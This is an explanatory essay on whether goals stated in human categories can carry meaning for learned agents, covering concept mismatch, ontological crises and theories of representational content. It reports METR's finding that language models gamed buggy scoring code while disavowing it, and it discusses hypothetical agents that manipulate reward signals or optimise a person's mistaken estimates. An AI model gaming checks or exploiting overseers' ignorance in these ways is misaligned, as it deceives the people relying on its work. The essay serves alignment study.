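# Can goals written in human categories be meaningful to a learned agent with categories of its own?

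## What would it take for a goal to be meaningful to a learned agent?

An artificial agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a program that plays chess, a robot that tidies a kitchen, or a language model that edits files on a computer. People give these agents goals stated in human categories, such as "healthy", "safe" or "harm". When programmers also wrote the machine's categories, this raised few puzzles about meaning. The most capable agents now acquire their categories in training, so nobody can simply look up what in them corresponds to "healthy", or whether anything does. Philosophers of mind, cognitive scientists and AI researchers have all worked on this problem, with different ideas of what meaning is.

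A household robot might be given one instruction, to keep the plants healthy, while its owner is away for a month. Robots close to this already exist. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) put GPT Astra, a model that takes in both images and text, in charge of a humanoid robot in an unfamiliar kitchen and asked it to throw away the milk and juice cartons "that have gone bad". The robot's library of skills covers walking, grasping, placing and opening drawers, but the model has to decide which cartons count as bad.

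### Categories people write and categories that form in training

Suppose first that an engineer programs the plant robot by hand. She has to write down what will count as a leaf, as dry soil and as a healthy plant. *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection* (Molhi, Gupta and Algumaei, 2026) uses a rule of this kind to find the leaf in a photograph. A pixel belongs to the leaf if its hue, saturation and brightness all fall within ranges that the researchers picked. The rule is crude. It may miss a badly discoloured leaf, as the researchers acknowledge, and it would accept a piece of cardboard painted the right colour. But anyone can read the rule, see what "leaf" means in this program, and change it. However, the program has only the categories somebody thought to include. In the monkey-and-bananas problem, a classic exercise of early AI, the machine was given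 a world already sorted into boxes, bananas and what was above what. It could plan a way to reach the bananas, but it couldn't represent that they were rotten.

To train a system, an engineer instead sets up a neural network, a large web of simple arithmetic units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. A procedure feeds in a photograph of a plant, compares the network's answer with the right one, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this with many photographs until the network sorts them well, without anyone having written a rule for sorting them. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that the company's language models likewise learn their own strategies during training, and that the developers do not understand how the models do most of what they do.

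A learned agent is a system that acts and whose internal workings come from training. People often still supply the labels. PlantVillage, the most studied collection of plant-disease photographs, sorts its pictures into human categories such as tomato late blight. The labels don't determine which features of a picture a network learns to use when it applies them.

What the network has in place of written rules is representations. A representation is an internal state that carries information about something and that the system uses in acting. Many researchers use the word more loosely. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, compared its uses in philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, and at the permissive end any state that varies reliably with a thing represents it, so that a heart rate represents excitement. At the demanding end the state must also have an effect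 on what the system does. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) turns the demanding sense into tests for a neural network. A pattern of activity represents a property if it meets three conditions:

- a probe, which is a separate classifier that takes the activity as its input, can recover the property;
- the network uses that information in its task;
- the pattern can also occur in error, when the property is absent.

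*Representation in large language models* (2025) disputes the need for the condition about error, and requires a representation to help explain behaviour across a range of tasks. In the plant robot, that would be a state that affects watering, repotting and what the robot reports to its owner by phone.

The content of a representation is what it is about and what it attributes to that thing. For example, a representation might have the content that the fern is dry. What gives a state one content rather than another is an old dispute. A category, or concept, is a way of sorting things as alike. An agent's ontology is the whole set of variables and kinds of thing in which it models the world. It may differ from the everyday ontology of plants, pots and people, and it can change as the agent learns. This is the source of a well-known puzzle about an agent that has the goal of making diamonds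 but whose physics contains nothing corresponding to "diamond".

A goal specification is whatever people use to convey a goal to an agent. It can be a formula, which for the plant robot might count living leaves. The informal essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* uses the example of a machine that maximises the number of paperclips in the world, and observes that the formula presupposes a model of the world with paperclips in it. A specification can also be a reward, a number that the agent receives when things go well, such as a point for every day on which the owner checks by camera and presses a button. People can also give examples from which the robot is to work out what the owner wants, such as a thousand photographs of thriving and ailing plants, or the owner's own daily care. Rane, Sucholutsky and Ho (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, analysed goals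 inferred from behaviour and showed that the inference goes systematically wrong if it neglects the concepts the person was thinking in. Finally, people can state a goal in sentences. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* counts among written specifications both the document a developer uses to train a model and the instructions the model receives in use.

Even when the goal "count the living leaves" is written as a formula, which is more precise than a sentence and looks much safer, it needs something in the robot that picks out living leaves. If the robot is a learned agent, nobody wrote the part that does this.

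### Counterpart, match and significance

"Does the robot understand the instruction?" runs together three questions that have different answers and call for different tests.

*Does the robot have any counterpart of "healthy plant"?* A counterpart is an internal state that the robot uses and that matches the human category, at least in familiar cases. For nearly everything of the sort the robot met in training, the state is active if people would call the thing a healthy plant and inactive if they would not.

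*Does the counterpart match the human category?* The agreement must also hold for new cases, such as a plastic fern, a dying rubber plant with leaves painted green, or a healthy tree that has dropped its leaves for winter. Good performance in training cannot guarantee this, because many rules, such as "green and leafy", agree with P on every training case but differ from it on others.

The category has significance for the robot if it matters to the robot, so that it guides what the robot does. This requires more than the use that makes a state a representation. The robot might use its estimate of plant health to answer correctly every time the owner phones to ask, and still water the plants on a fixed schedule.

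A robot may lack a counterpart to its owner's category of plant health, meaning that none of its internal states tracks plant health as such. Strictly speaking, it then has nothing that could match or fail to match the owner's category, but its behaviour can look as though it had a matching one. For example, it might have one routine that responds to drooping fronds, another that weighs the cactus pot, and a timetable for the orchids. With these, all the plants could thrive and the robot could sort them as the owner would.

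A trained network can predict accurately without relying on the concepts a human would use. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tests whether a model that accurately predicts the paths of planets uses anything like Newton's mechanics. The model was trained a little further on a small set of examples in which the correct output was the force on the planet, then tested on how it extrapolated. A model already organised around Newtonian force should extend those examples correctly, but this one produced forces that fitted a nonsensical law. The result rules out Newtonian force as what the model relies on, but doesn't show what it relies on instead.

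*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) shows the same possibility in a tiny image-drawing network. The network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, and the resulting picture is a symmetrical skull. In one version, a single regularity inside the network produces both halves. Ordinary training usually gives a network that draws the skull through two separate, tangled pathways, one for each side. That large models are built this way is a conjecture. If they are, it matters for goals, because people want to correct an agent once and have the correction carry over to similar cases, whereas the patchwork robot learns nothing about orchids when its owner teaches it that a fern can be overwatered.

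A mismatch is harder to notice because, by definition, it causes no trouble in familiar cases. *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset* (2022) reports on a model whose only input was eight background pixels from each photograph. Its accuracy was 49%, against 2.6% for guessing, according to Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*. The backgrounds are plain, so people probably took the pictures under conditions that differed between classes and affected the backdrop's colour. That colour helps predict disease within the dataset, but not for a plant on a windowsill. The eight-pixel result shows that a model can use this shortcut, though not that every network does. However, the accuracy of an early network did fall from 99% on PlantVillage to 31% on photographs from elsewhere.

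People can repair a mismatch they have thought of. Molhi and colleagues trained a network further on a mixture of ordinary photographs, leaves cut out and placed on black, and leaves set against random noise. It then scored 96.6% on leaves alone and 23.6% on backgrounds alone, compared with 6.7% for guessing among the 15 classes. They attributed part of the remaining accuracy on backgrounds to leaf outlines still visible after the leaves were cut out. These results are good evidence that this network mostly relies on the leaf, but they are no evidence about how it would classify plastic leaves, because the study didn't include any.

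A child who answers a few questions about plants correctly will probably answer others correctly too. The talk *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) gives a reason not to assume the same of current models, whose pattern of successes and failures is unlike that of any natural intelligence. Inspecting the network does not settle the matter either. Dalal and colleagues checked 48,013 pairings of a hidden unit with a nameable visual property, such as a texture or an edge, and 27.4% of them held up on new images. The share did not rise with the network's dependence on the image background. It was lowest, at 19.2%, for a set of cassava images where that dependence was strong, and highest, at 40.5%, for sugarcane, where it was moderate. How easily people can name a network's internal states is therefore a poor guide to whether it relies on the leaf or the background.

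Significance can fail even when the other two seem to be in place. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a research group that tests AI systems, describes language models that were given automatically scored programming tasks. Several exploited bugs in the scoring code instead of solving the problem. When the testers asked, the models disavowed such strategies and showed awareness that users did not want them. So the models used something like the category "what the user wants" when answering questions, but the score guided their work on the tasks. A sceptic can reply that saying the right words is weak evidence that the models have the category.

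Robots show the same split without any conversation. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed a robot's instruction from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, with both in view, and made similar swaps in other scenes. Success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to continue with the original task. Fei and colleagues concluded that the models tend to ignore language completely. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, ran the same kind of swap on four newer robot models. In simulation, between 86.5% and 98.3% of attempts still went to the old object, and at most 13% to the one requested. But language still affected what the robots did. On one set of tasks, replacing the instruction with a random sentence cut success from about 97% to 12% or less. And in the two models they probed, a simple classifier could recover the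 name of the requested object from the internal activity almost perfectly.

The probes behind that last finding read the part of the network that processes the instruction, so they show that the network had encoded the name, not that the robot had a rich category of tomato sauce. Still, the robot did not fail because it lost the request. In many robot datasets each scene goes with one task, so a robot can predict what to do from the scene alone. A plant robot trained only in homes where "keep the plants healthy" was paired with a watering round at nine might make the same round when the owner asks it to let the cactus dry out.

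Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that people and AI systems must align their concepts before they can even attempt to align their values. In the terms used above, match has to come before significance. The plant robot example supports this, because a mismatched category does more damage the more strongly it guides the robot's actions. If the robot uses greenness only in its reports, the owner gets some wrong reports, but if its goal is to produce greenness, it can achieve that with less effort by painting the leaves than by watering for a month.

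### Two accounts of meaning

Philosophers disagree about which of these questions is about meaning. On a representational account, a goal means something to an agent if the agent has internal states that are about the right things, here plants and their condition, and that can be accurate or inaccurate. The question of a counterpart therefore comes first, because without one nothing in the robot corresponds to the instruction. Match then measures how well the goal has carried over, and significance is a further question about what the state does.

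Others doubt that intelligent action needs such states at all. The roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed doing without them, and Müller (2007), in *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, judged his proposal promising for fully intelligent agents, though not for conscious ones. Enactivists also reject the picture of the mind as a processor of representations, and they begin with living things. They hold that meaning arises in the activity by which an organism keeps itself alive, and that things have meaning for it as good or bad for its own continuation (they call this sense-making). On this account, meaning takes more than guiding behaviour. A robot could track the health of the ferns and act on it without a single mistake, but the instruction would still mean nothing to the robot if it had nothing at stake when they died.

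## What happens to a goal when the agent's model of the world lacks its terms?

The terms of a goal can disappear from an agent's model after the agent has begun to pursue the goal. Suppose an engineer gives the plant robot a simple model in which every plant is either healthy or dead, and writes the goal in terms of that model. The robot then learns a more accurate model, with variables for root fungi, sap pressure and dormant buds but none for "healthy". It can now predict much better what will happen to the plants, but it can no longer tell which outcomes count as good.

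Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) described this difficulty for an agent that replaces its own model of the world. Writers on AI alignment, the study of how to get AI systems to pursue what people intend, later restated it for a machine that makes diamond, and then for a person and a machine whose models differed from the start.

### An agent that replaces its own model

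A utility function assigns a number to each possible state of the world, with higher numbers for better states. A programmer who writes one by hand can only assign numbers to states in a model she knows. If the agent switches to another model, the function has no values for the new states, and the agent cannot plan until it has translated its goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature. In classical physics, temperature depends on the movement of atoms, but a quantum model may contain no reference to atoms.

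A programmer could avoid the crisis by defining utility on the agent's inputs, such as a reward signal, because the inputs keep their format whatever the agent comes to believe. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people care about changes in the world, for which a reward is only a proxy, and the agent may find ways to manipulate the signal.

He proposes a translation instead, for models with a finite number of states. Each model has a table Tˣ for every action x, with the probability that x leads from any one state to any other, and a table A with the probability of each sensor reading in each state. A subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. A map φ turns each new state s into a probability distribution over the old states t, and the new utility of s is the average of the old utilities, weighted by φ:

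U₁(s) = Σₜ φ(t | s) · U₀(t)

The work lies in finding φ. De Blanc looks for the map that makes the two models as nearly interchangeable as possible, and uses a second map, ψ, to go from old states to new ones. (He writes it φ⁻¹, although it need not be an exact inverse.) The agent can predict the effect of an action directly in the new model. It can also translate the present state into old terms, predict with the old model, and translate the result back. With good maps the two routes agree, in both directions, and the two models predict the same sensor readings. So the procedure picks the φ and ψ that minimise

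Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψ T₀ˣ φ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀ φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φ T₁ˣ ψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ ψ)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, added up over the columns of each table. (The paper's displayed formula has an extra map in the two sensor terms, and the sizes of the tables then clash. This version follows the explanation in its text.)

In the test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers the corridor has five squares. De Blanc ran a simple search for φ ten times from random starting points and kept the best result. This φ maps each end to the corresponding old end, and the second and fourth squares to the old second and third. The middle square has no obvious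 counterpart, and φ splits it almost evenly between the old second square (0.503) and the old third (0.496). The right end therefore has a utility of 1 and every other square 0, as most people would expect.

This success depends partly on the choice of goal. The middle square resembles two old squares that were both worth 0, so how φ divides it between them doesn't matter. If the goal had been to stand on the third of the four squares, the same φ would give the new fourth square a utility of 1 and the new third square 0.496, which is not what a programmer who meant "third from the left" would want.

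The plant robot can run into the same trouble with only three states. Let the old model contain A, a healthy plant, with utility 1, and B, a dead plant, with utility 0. The new model contains a state c, a dormant plant, and the best φ maps c to A with weight 0.6 and to B with weight 0.4. Then

U₁(c) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

The weight of 0.6 measures how closely a dormant plant looks and behaves like a healthy one. Nobody chose it to reflect how much the owner values dormant plants. If it were the probability that the plant is healthy, the sum would be an ordinary expected utility and would make sense, but the robot may already know everything about the plant's condition. The weight still affects what the robot does. Suppose that utilities add up across plants, and that there is enough water either to keep ten plants growing while ten others die or to keep all twenty dormant. The first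 plan scores 10 and the second 12, so the robot lets all the plants go dormant. With a weight of 0.4, the second plan would score 8, and the robot would keep ten plants growing.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and notes that nobody could compute it for large models. A later essay, *What's a good ontology?* (2015), describes it as a preliminary attempt and lists what remains to be done, such as finding which changes in the number of a model's variables leave its answers the same.

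### A machine that makes diamond

*Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a website that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky started, asks for a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The program may use unlimited computing power. Diamond is a deliberately easy goal because it seems to have an exact definition (carbon atoms, each bound to four other carbon atoms) and raises none of the disputes that "healthy" would. But it is still unknown what carbon ultimately consists of and how the agent's model represents it.

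The article starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent. AIXI considers every program that could be producing its inputs, favours those that have predicted well, and chooses the actions for which they predict the most reward. To make AIXI pursue diamonds, a programmer would have to replace the reward with a count of diamonds. The program that predicts best may well contain a detailed model of the world, but its format is unknown, and there is no general rule for finding the diamonds in an arbitrary program. Only the program's outputs have a known meaning, as predictions of what AIXI's webcam will record. A programmer could use these predictions to reward images of diamonds, but AIXI would then make the webcam record such images, whether or not there were any diamonds.

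The programmer might therefore allow only hypotheses in a format she can read. Arbital describes a version called AIXI-atomic, which considers only universes of classical atoms, with carbon as type 6. In any future the agent considers, a short function can count the type-6 atoms bound to four others of type 6. This works until experiments reveal atomic nuclei and quantum effects. A sensible agent would conclude that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons plus its electrons, and carry on making diamond. AIXI-atomic can't, because none of its hypotheses contains a nucleus. The simplest one that still fits the data is a universe of classical atoms containing a gigantic computer that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's webcam. So the agent tries to make diamond in the imagined universe outside the computer, and it isn't obvious what it would then do in the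 real one. Arbital notes that an agent certain that carbon is fundamental behaves exactly like one that accepts other universes as possible but doesn't care what happens in them.

Physicists have known about quantum fields for less than a century, and physics may change again, so writing the goal in today's physics would only postpone the problem. The agent's categories may also change without any new physics. A practical agent would think about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry. According to Arbital, it would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamond long before it found new particles. When the article was written, there was no accepted theory of how to reason with probabilities across these levels of description.

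Other proposals let the model change, and give the agent a way to find diamond in whatever model it has:

- Programmers could restrict the agent to a readable language of causes and effects, in the hope that the best model has a category for diamond in it. But a network of causes might predict well by simulating some other program, and the diamonds would then be hidden in that program.
- The agent could search its model for things that fit a description, such as "bound to four similar things". Silicon crystals fit this one too, and to write a stricter description the programmers must know how the model represents the parts of an atom.
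- The goal could refer to whatever causes a set of labelled diamond photographs. The camera is also among the causes. The article credits Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, with a stranger objection: a distant superintelligence could simulate many agents with the same inputs, and so make itself the most probable cause.
- The agent could ask its programmers when it is in doubt. It would have to find them first, and if its definition of a programmer mentions carbon atoms, the problem starts again.

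Suppose the agent does find carbon in the new model. It then learns that some carbon atoms, those of carbon-14, have two more neutrons than the usual kind. They form the same bonds but are heavier. The old definition doesn't settle whether a diamond made of them is really diamond, because its writers didn't know about neutrons. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Someone may know all the facts about a chimpanzee's brain and still have to decide how much to care about it, and any new definition of "person" in terms of brain regions contains such a decision. The procedure's 0.6 for dormant plants is also such a decision, made by default.

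This makes a fully automatic solution look suspicious. *Implications of automated ontology identification* supposes that a method could learn the right translation from a small set of human answers to purely factual questions. If the right translation depends on human values, the method must have gotten information about those values from somewhere. One reader suggested that it came from the assumption that a true boundary exists, but that assumption is in doubt for carbon-14.

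In an unsigned comment under Arbital's article, a critic rejects the whole approach and argues that the problem is an artefact of the diamond example. Diamond is so easy to define, the critic says, that people are tempted to write its definition directly into a model of the world, which everyone agrees is hopeless for real goals. In the critic's view, an agent that learned from experience what "programmer" refers to can use the same method again when its theory of physics changes, or its beliefs about the word will adjust along with its other beliefs. The critic adds that the philosopher Nick Bostrom independently made the same objection. The critic still considers it a real problem to get an agent to care about things in the world.

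The objection is largely right for learned agents. No one hard-codes a language model's physics, and a model that has read about jewellers, drill bits and crystal lattices has many ways to identify diamonds when one theory changes. The remaining doubt is whether the agent's category matches the human one. If the training examples never distinguished carbon-12 from carbon-14, for example, the agent's category may include or exclude carbon-14 for reasons unrelated to what people want.

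### Human values as functions of a human model

Both de Blanc and Arbital begin with a programmer who has at least one model in which the goal is clear. John Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, begins with a person, whose model nobody wrote and nobody can read. To show that human irrationality isn't the cause of the trouble, he treats the person as a perfect reasoner with a causal model, which is a set of variables with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each effect given its causes. In the plant owner's model, watering affects the moisture of the soil, moisture affects the roots, the roots affect the leaves, and the leaves affect what she sees. She observes only the last of these. The state of the roots is a latent variable, which she infers and never sees. She chooses the action a with the highest

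E[u(X) | do(action = a)]

Here X stands for all the variables in her model, u is her utility function, and E is the expected value. The "do" means that she brings the action about, rather than merely learning that it has happened.

The problem comes from the owner's utility function, u. She cares about her plants, and hardly at all about the light that reaches her eyes, so u is mostly a function of latent variables. It depends on their true values, not on her estimates of them. Wentworth gives the example of people who pay to have their names on a plaque in a spacecraft that will leave the solar system. If someone removes the plaque before the launch, the people who paid will not have got what they wanted, even though they will never find out. A person can even value the happiness of strangers she will never think about, since she only has to compare the effects of her own actions to choose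 between them.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) has a compact way to write this dependence on a person's categories. For any course of events ξ, the person's ontology gives the degree λ(ξ, ω) to which each feature ω is present, and R(ω) is how much she likes that feature. The value of the whole is

G(ξ) = Σ_ω λ(ξ, ω) · R(ω)

R is a list with one entry for each of her features, so an agent that describes events with other features has nothing to multiply the entries by.

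An agent that aims for whatever a person judges to be good can end up exploiting what the person doesn't know. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world a genocide is taking place in a country that gets little attention. The pictures usually don't show it, so the person ranks that world as high as a peaceful one. Occasionally they include a news photograph of a mass grave, and the person ranks that world low. From these answers the AI may learn to prefer genocides that stay out of the news, because it is optimising the person's estimate of utility. If the AI instead describes its actions and asks for a ranking of those, people can't work out all the effects and may lack the terms for some of them. Premodern thinkers, for example, could not have ranked a plan that involved genetic engineering.

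Observing what people do also doesn't show whether their goals are about latent variables or only about observations and actions. We can replace any utility function on latent variables with its expected value given what the person sees and does. The new function refers only to observations and actions but leads to exactly the same choices. A complete record of the owner's watering would therefore not show which of the two functions she has. More generally, the survey *Math for AI safety* (2026) states that, without further assumptions, the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a model and a goal.

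The AI needs to know which things in the world, or which variables in its own model, correspond to the latent variables in the person's model. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem, because to the person these variables feel like pointers to real things. The meaning of "correspond" also has to be clear. Some of the person's variables don't correspond to anything real. For example, a person may want ghosts to be happy, not just to seem happy. What should an AI do for this person if there are no ghosts?

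If the AI uses the person's model, the goal is well defined but the predictions may be badly wrong, whereas a better model predicts well but may contain nothing that the goal refers to. Wentworth sees hope in some cases. "Tree" refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and an alien could notice that examining one tree gives information about others. He later developed this idea into a theory of natural latents, which are categories that any good predictor would have reason to share. *Math for AI safety* treats it as an open question whether two models that make identical predictions must have variables that translate into one another.

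### Replies to the pointers problem

The ghost example puzzled many readers, because if there are no ghosts, none of them is unhappy and the AI can ignore them. Abram Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, repairs the example by making ghosts more important. In his version, a whole community explains honesty, diligence and the ban on killing relatives by what pleases the ghosts of its ancestors. A member who learns that there are no ghosts might keep the rules and drop the explanation. She might give up every value she had explained this way and be left with physical pleasure, beauty and dancing. Or she might try to work out which values she would have come to hold anyway. An AI with a perfect model of her could predict her reaction, but that isn't enough if she would not trust that reaction and would want time and help to think it through.

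Demski's other example is depression. People talk about it as a single hidden condition that causes the symptoms, while many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. Suppose people ask an AI to eliminate depression, and the AI models all the separate problems and their links but has no variable for depression itself. It should not try to convince them that depression has gone, and it would do the job poorly if it used their cruder model. Demski also doubts that it should always use the best available translation, because the best may still be bad. He proposes that the people who want help should judge, by their own standards, whether the AI's estimate tracks the truth about depression. If the estimate only had to agree with theirs, the AI could succeed by fooling them. People can make this judgement about someone who knows more than they do, as when a patient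 trusts a distinguished psychiatrist's diagnosis over her own.

This eases the dilemma, because the AI can use its better model as long as people have reason to trust it on what they care about. It doesn't provide a formula like de Blanc's, and in a case such as the dormant plant there may be no right answer until somebody decides. Demski accepts this, and thinks that where a hidden variable may not objectively exist, it is up to people to say what would count as a more accurate model of it. They might even drop the concept of "depression" and approve a plan they expect to do good on other grounds.

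Wentworth also separates the mismatch of ontologies from four neighbouring problems. First, people cannot evaluate complicated options properly. Second, they need some short instruction that directs a machine towards values they can't write out in full. Third, behaviour doesn't reveal values, and a result by Stuart Armstrong shows that a preference for simple explanations won't help, since the opposite of a person's values can fit just as well. Fourth, a machine that serves human values while still unsure of them may have an incentive to make those values easier to satisfy. These distinctions count against one of his own examples. The person who ranks the pictures already has the category of genocide and lacks only information, so that failure would occur even if the AI shared all of her categories.

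Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, reviewed Wentworth's post and judged its question important but not very new, because de Blanc had posed much the same one for a single agent. Her main objection is that Wentworth gives the person a fixed model. Real people learn, so they must already have some way of applying their values to models they don't yet hold. In Kosoy's sketch of how this could work, the person has a loose basic model, which leaves much about the world open, and a utility function that applies to that model's states. Every detailed hypothesis the person can entertain comes with a map from its own states to those of the basic model, so adopting a new hypothesis never leaves a goal undefined.

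De Blanc's agent has to construct its map after the crisis, whereas Kosoy's scheme avoids the crisis. The drawback is that the basic model can never change, so it must be loose enough to fit whatever the world turns out to be like. AIXI-atomic shows what can happen when it is not. Two hypotheses might also predict exactly the same observations, with one mapping dormant plants to "healthy" and the other to "dead", and no evidence can decide between them. If the robot initially gives the first a probability of 0.6, dormant plants are again worth 0.6. Kosoy lists such ambiguities among the scheme's open questions.

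### One problem or several?

Rao Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a master's thesis in philosophy at the University of Tartu, argues that researchers have lumped together problems of very different difficulty. Some arise because the new model is finer or coarser than the old one. The easiest of these have a bridge law, a statement that identifies a category in one theory with a category in the other, as when physicists identify heat with the motion of molecules. The problem is harder when many different lower-level arrangements produce the same higher-level thing, as with pain, which may be a different physical state in a human and in a chimpanzee. The hardest cases arise when the new theory replaces the old concepts, as Einstein's theory did with Newton's concept of mass. Pärnpuu thinks logic and more data are not enough in these cases, and the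 agent has to understand the theories.

The division is useful, but the ranking is a less convincing guide to what happens to goals, because how hard a category is to translate is separate from how much depends on its unclear cases. A 500-kilogram limit on a lift's load works the same under Newton's and Einstein's theories, because the two agree almost exactly at the speed of a lift. Carbon has a simple bridge law (a nucleus with six protons), but the law doesn't settle what a diamond maker should do about carbon-14.

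Other problems arise when the level of detail stays the same but the context changes. Pärnpuu describes an agent that looks after human health and defines a human as a biological organism with certain parameters. As people acquire artificial limbs and brain implants, the definition fits them less and less, and a patient who is partly machine could come to harm in surgery. Here people's own category is changing, and the agent has to follow it by attending to how they talk and behave. But it may follow them too closely. Some societies excluded slaves when they used the word "person", and an agent that learned the word there would have learned to exclude them too.

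*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that AI systems themselves cause such changes. When millions of people write with the help of language models, "honesty" has to cover questions about authorship that hardly came up before, and relationships with chatbots raise questions about consent that "respect user autonomy" was not written to address. The paper concludes that retraining on new human preferences cannot solve the problem, because people express those preferences in the old vocabulary. That seems too strong, since people revise their vocabulary, and preferences collected afterwards can reflect the revision. The danger is greater before then, when a system is already acting on new cases that its users have not yet made up their minds about.

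The ghosts are an example of what Pärnpuu calls warrantless goals, which rest on a mistake about the world. If people in the Middle Ages had built a machine to eradicate disease, they might have given it a model in which witches cause disease, and it would have started killing witches. It could eventually learn that this made no difference to the level of disease, but no bridge law connects witches to bacteria. The machine could recover only if its goal referred to disease as well as to witches, so that it still had a goal to pursue after witches disappeared from its model.

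Pärnpuu also reports Stuart Armstrong's informal ranking, by danger, of what an ontological crisis might do to an agent's goal. Armstrong rates the danger as low if the goal becomes so scrambled that the agent can't influence anything it refers to. He rates it highest if the goal has picked up a lot of noise, because people would have trouble detecting the change. Even a single wrong number can stay hidden for a long time. For example, a robot that values dormant plants at 0.6 would water all the plants normally for years, and its owner would discover the error only in the first drought.

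## What fixes the meaning of a learned representation?

De Blanc's programmer knew what the states in her old model meant because she had written it. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, holds that this kind of content comes from people's intentions, so a database can represent whatever its programmer intends. Nobody has such intentions about the units of a trained network. Suppose the plant robot has learned an internal state, H, that was active during training for nearly every healthy plant and inactive for nearly every ailing one. When H is inactive, the robot examines the plant and waters, feeds or repots it. H seems to correspond to "healthy plant", but in training it was also active for nearly everything green and leafy, and for nearly everything the owner liked the look of. What makes H mean one of these and not another?

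Philosophers call a theory that answers this question a metasemantics. They developed the main ones for animals and people, and any such theory must allow a representation to be wrong. A dying rubber plant whose leaves have been painted green activates H. If H means "healthy plant", the robot has made a mistake, but if H means "green and leafy", the robot is right about the leaves and whoever expected it to look after plants was mistaken.

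### Content from causes

The simplest idea is that a state means whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* starts with a crude version, in which a state represents that an F is present if and only if the presence of an F is always what causes it. If Joan sees a small fox and takes it for a cat, then small foxes can cause her state, so on this theory the state means "a cat or a small fox", and Joan is right. Likewise, the painted rubber plant widens the content of H to "a healthy plant or a painted one". The theory therefore counts every apparent mistake as correct. Philosophers, following Jerry Fodor, call this the disjunction problem.

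One repair is to count only the causes that operate in favourable conditions. For a network, the obvious choice for those conditions is training. If the robot met no painted plants in training, they aren't part of what H means, and H is in error if one activates it later. But training also includes the causes behind any shortcut the network learns. A disease-detecting state that responded to the telltale backdrops in PlantVillage would partly mean a backdrop.

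Fred Dretske based his account on information instead. In his sense, a state indicates a condition only if the condition holds and has a probability of one given the state and suitable background conditions. A state can't indicate something false, so indication alone can't explain error either. Dretske therefore proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A state can fail to perform this function, as a damaged heart can fail to pump, so it can represent something false.

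### Content from selection and training

Teleosemantic theories explain a representation's content by its function. Most of their defenders hold that function depends on history. For example, the heart's function is to pump blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping it. Language models have no such ancestry, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) concludes that a theory based only on evolution will struggle to explain what they represent. But training, like evolution, keeps what works, and *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) proposes that a configuration of weights gets its function from its part in minimising the loss, a measure of the network's errors in training. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) likewise extends teleosemantics from organisms to AI systems. Dretske and David Papineau had already accepted that learning can give functions to animals' internal states.

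Shea's version is the easiest to apply to the robot. Shea calls an outcome a task function of a system if the system produces it robustly, from a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances, and if the outcome's past effects explain why the system is now disposed to produce it. The explanation can be natural selection, learning from feedback, or that the outcome helped the organism persist. Enactivists treat something close to this kind of persistence as central to meaning. Deliberate design can replace such a history, but then the content is borrowed again. A state's content is the condition whose correlation with the state most directly explains how the system achieves the outcome.

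Suppose the robot earned a point for each day its plants were healthy. It learned to care for a plant when H was inactive, which earned points because H correlated with good health and the care revived unhealthy plants. So H means "healthy plant", and the robot is wrong when a painted plant activates H. This holds even though the points have no biological value. People learn to do things for money, and Shea notes that we can use money to explain what they do without explaining why it reinforces behaviour.

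Papineau begins with desires, which suits a question about goals. On his account, a desire's content is the effect for which selection or learning favoured it, and a belief's content is the condition that guarantees that actions based on it will satisfy the desire. If I want food and go to the fridge, my belief is that there is food in the fridge, because food there would make the trip succeed. Critics reply that success also depends on gravity and many other things I may have no beliefs about. They also point to desires too new to have been selected for anything, such as John's desire to bury his broken phone under a magnolia. The same difficulty arises when an owner gives a robot a new instruction. Papineau could answer that new desires recombine concepts that got their content in older ones. If so, "let the cactus dry out" has content for the robot only if training gave the robot separate,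 reusable states for cacti and for dryness.

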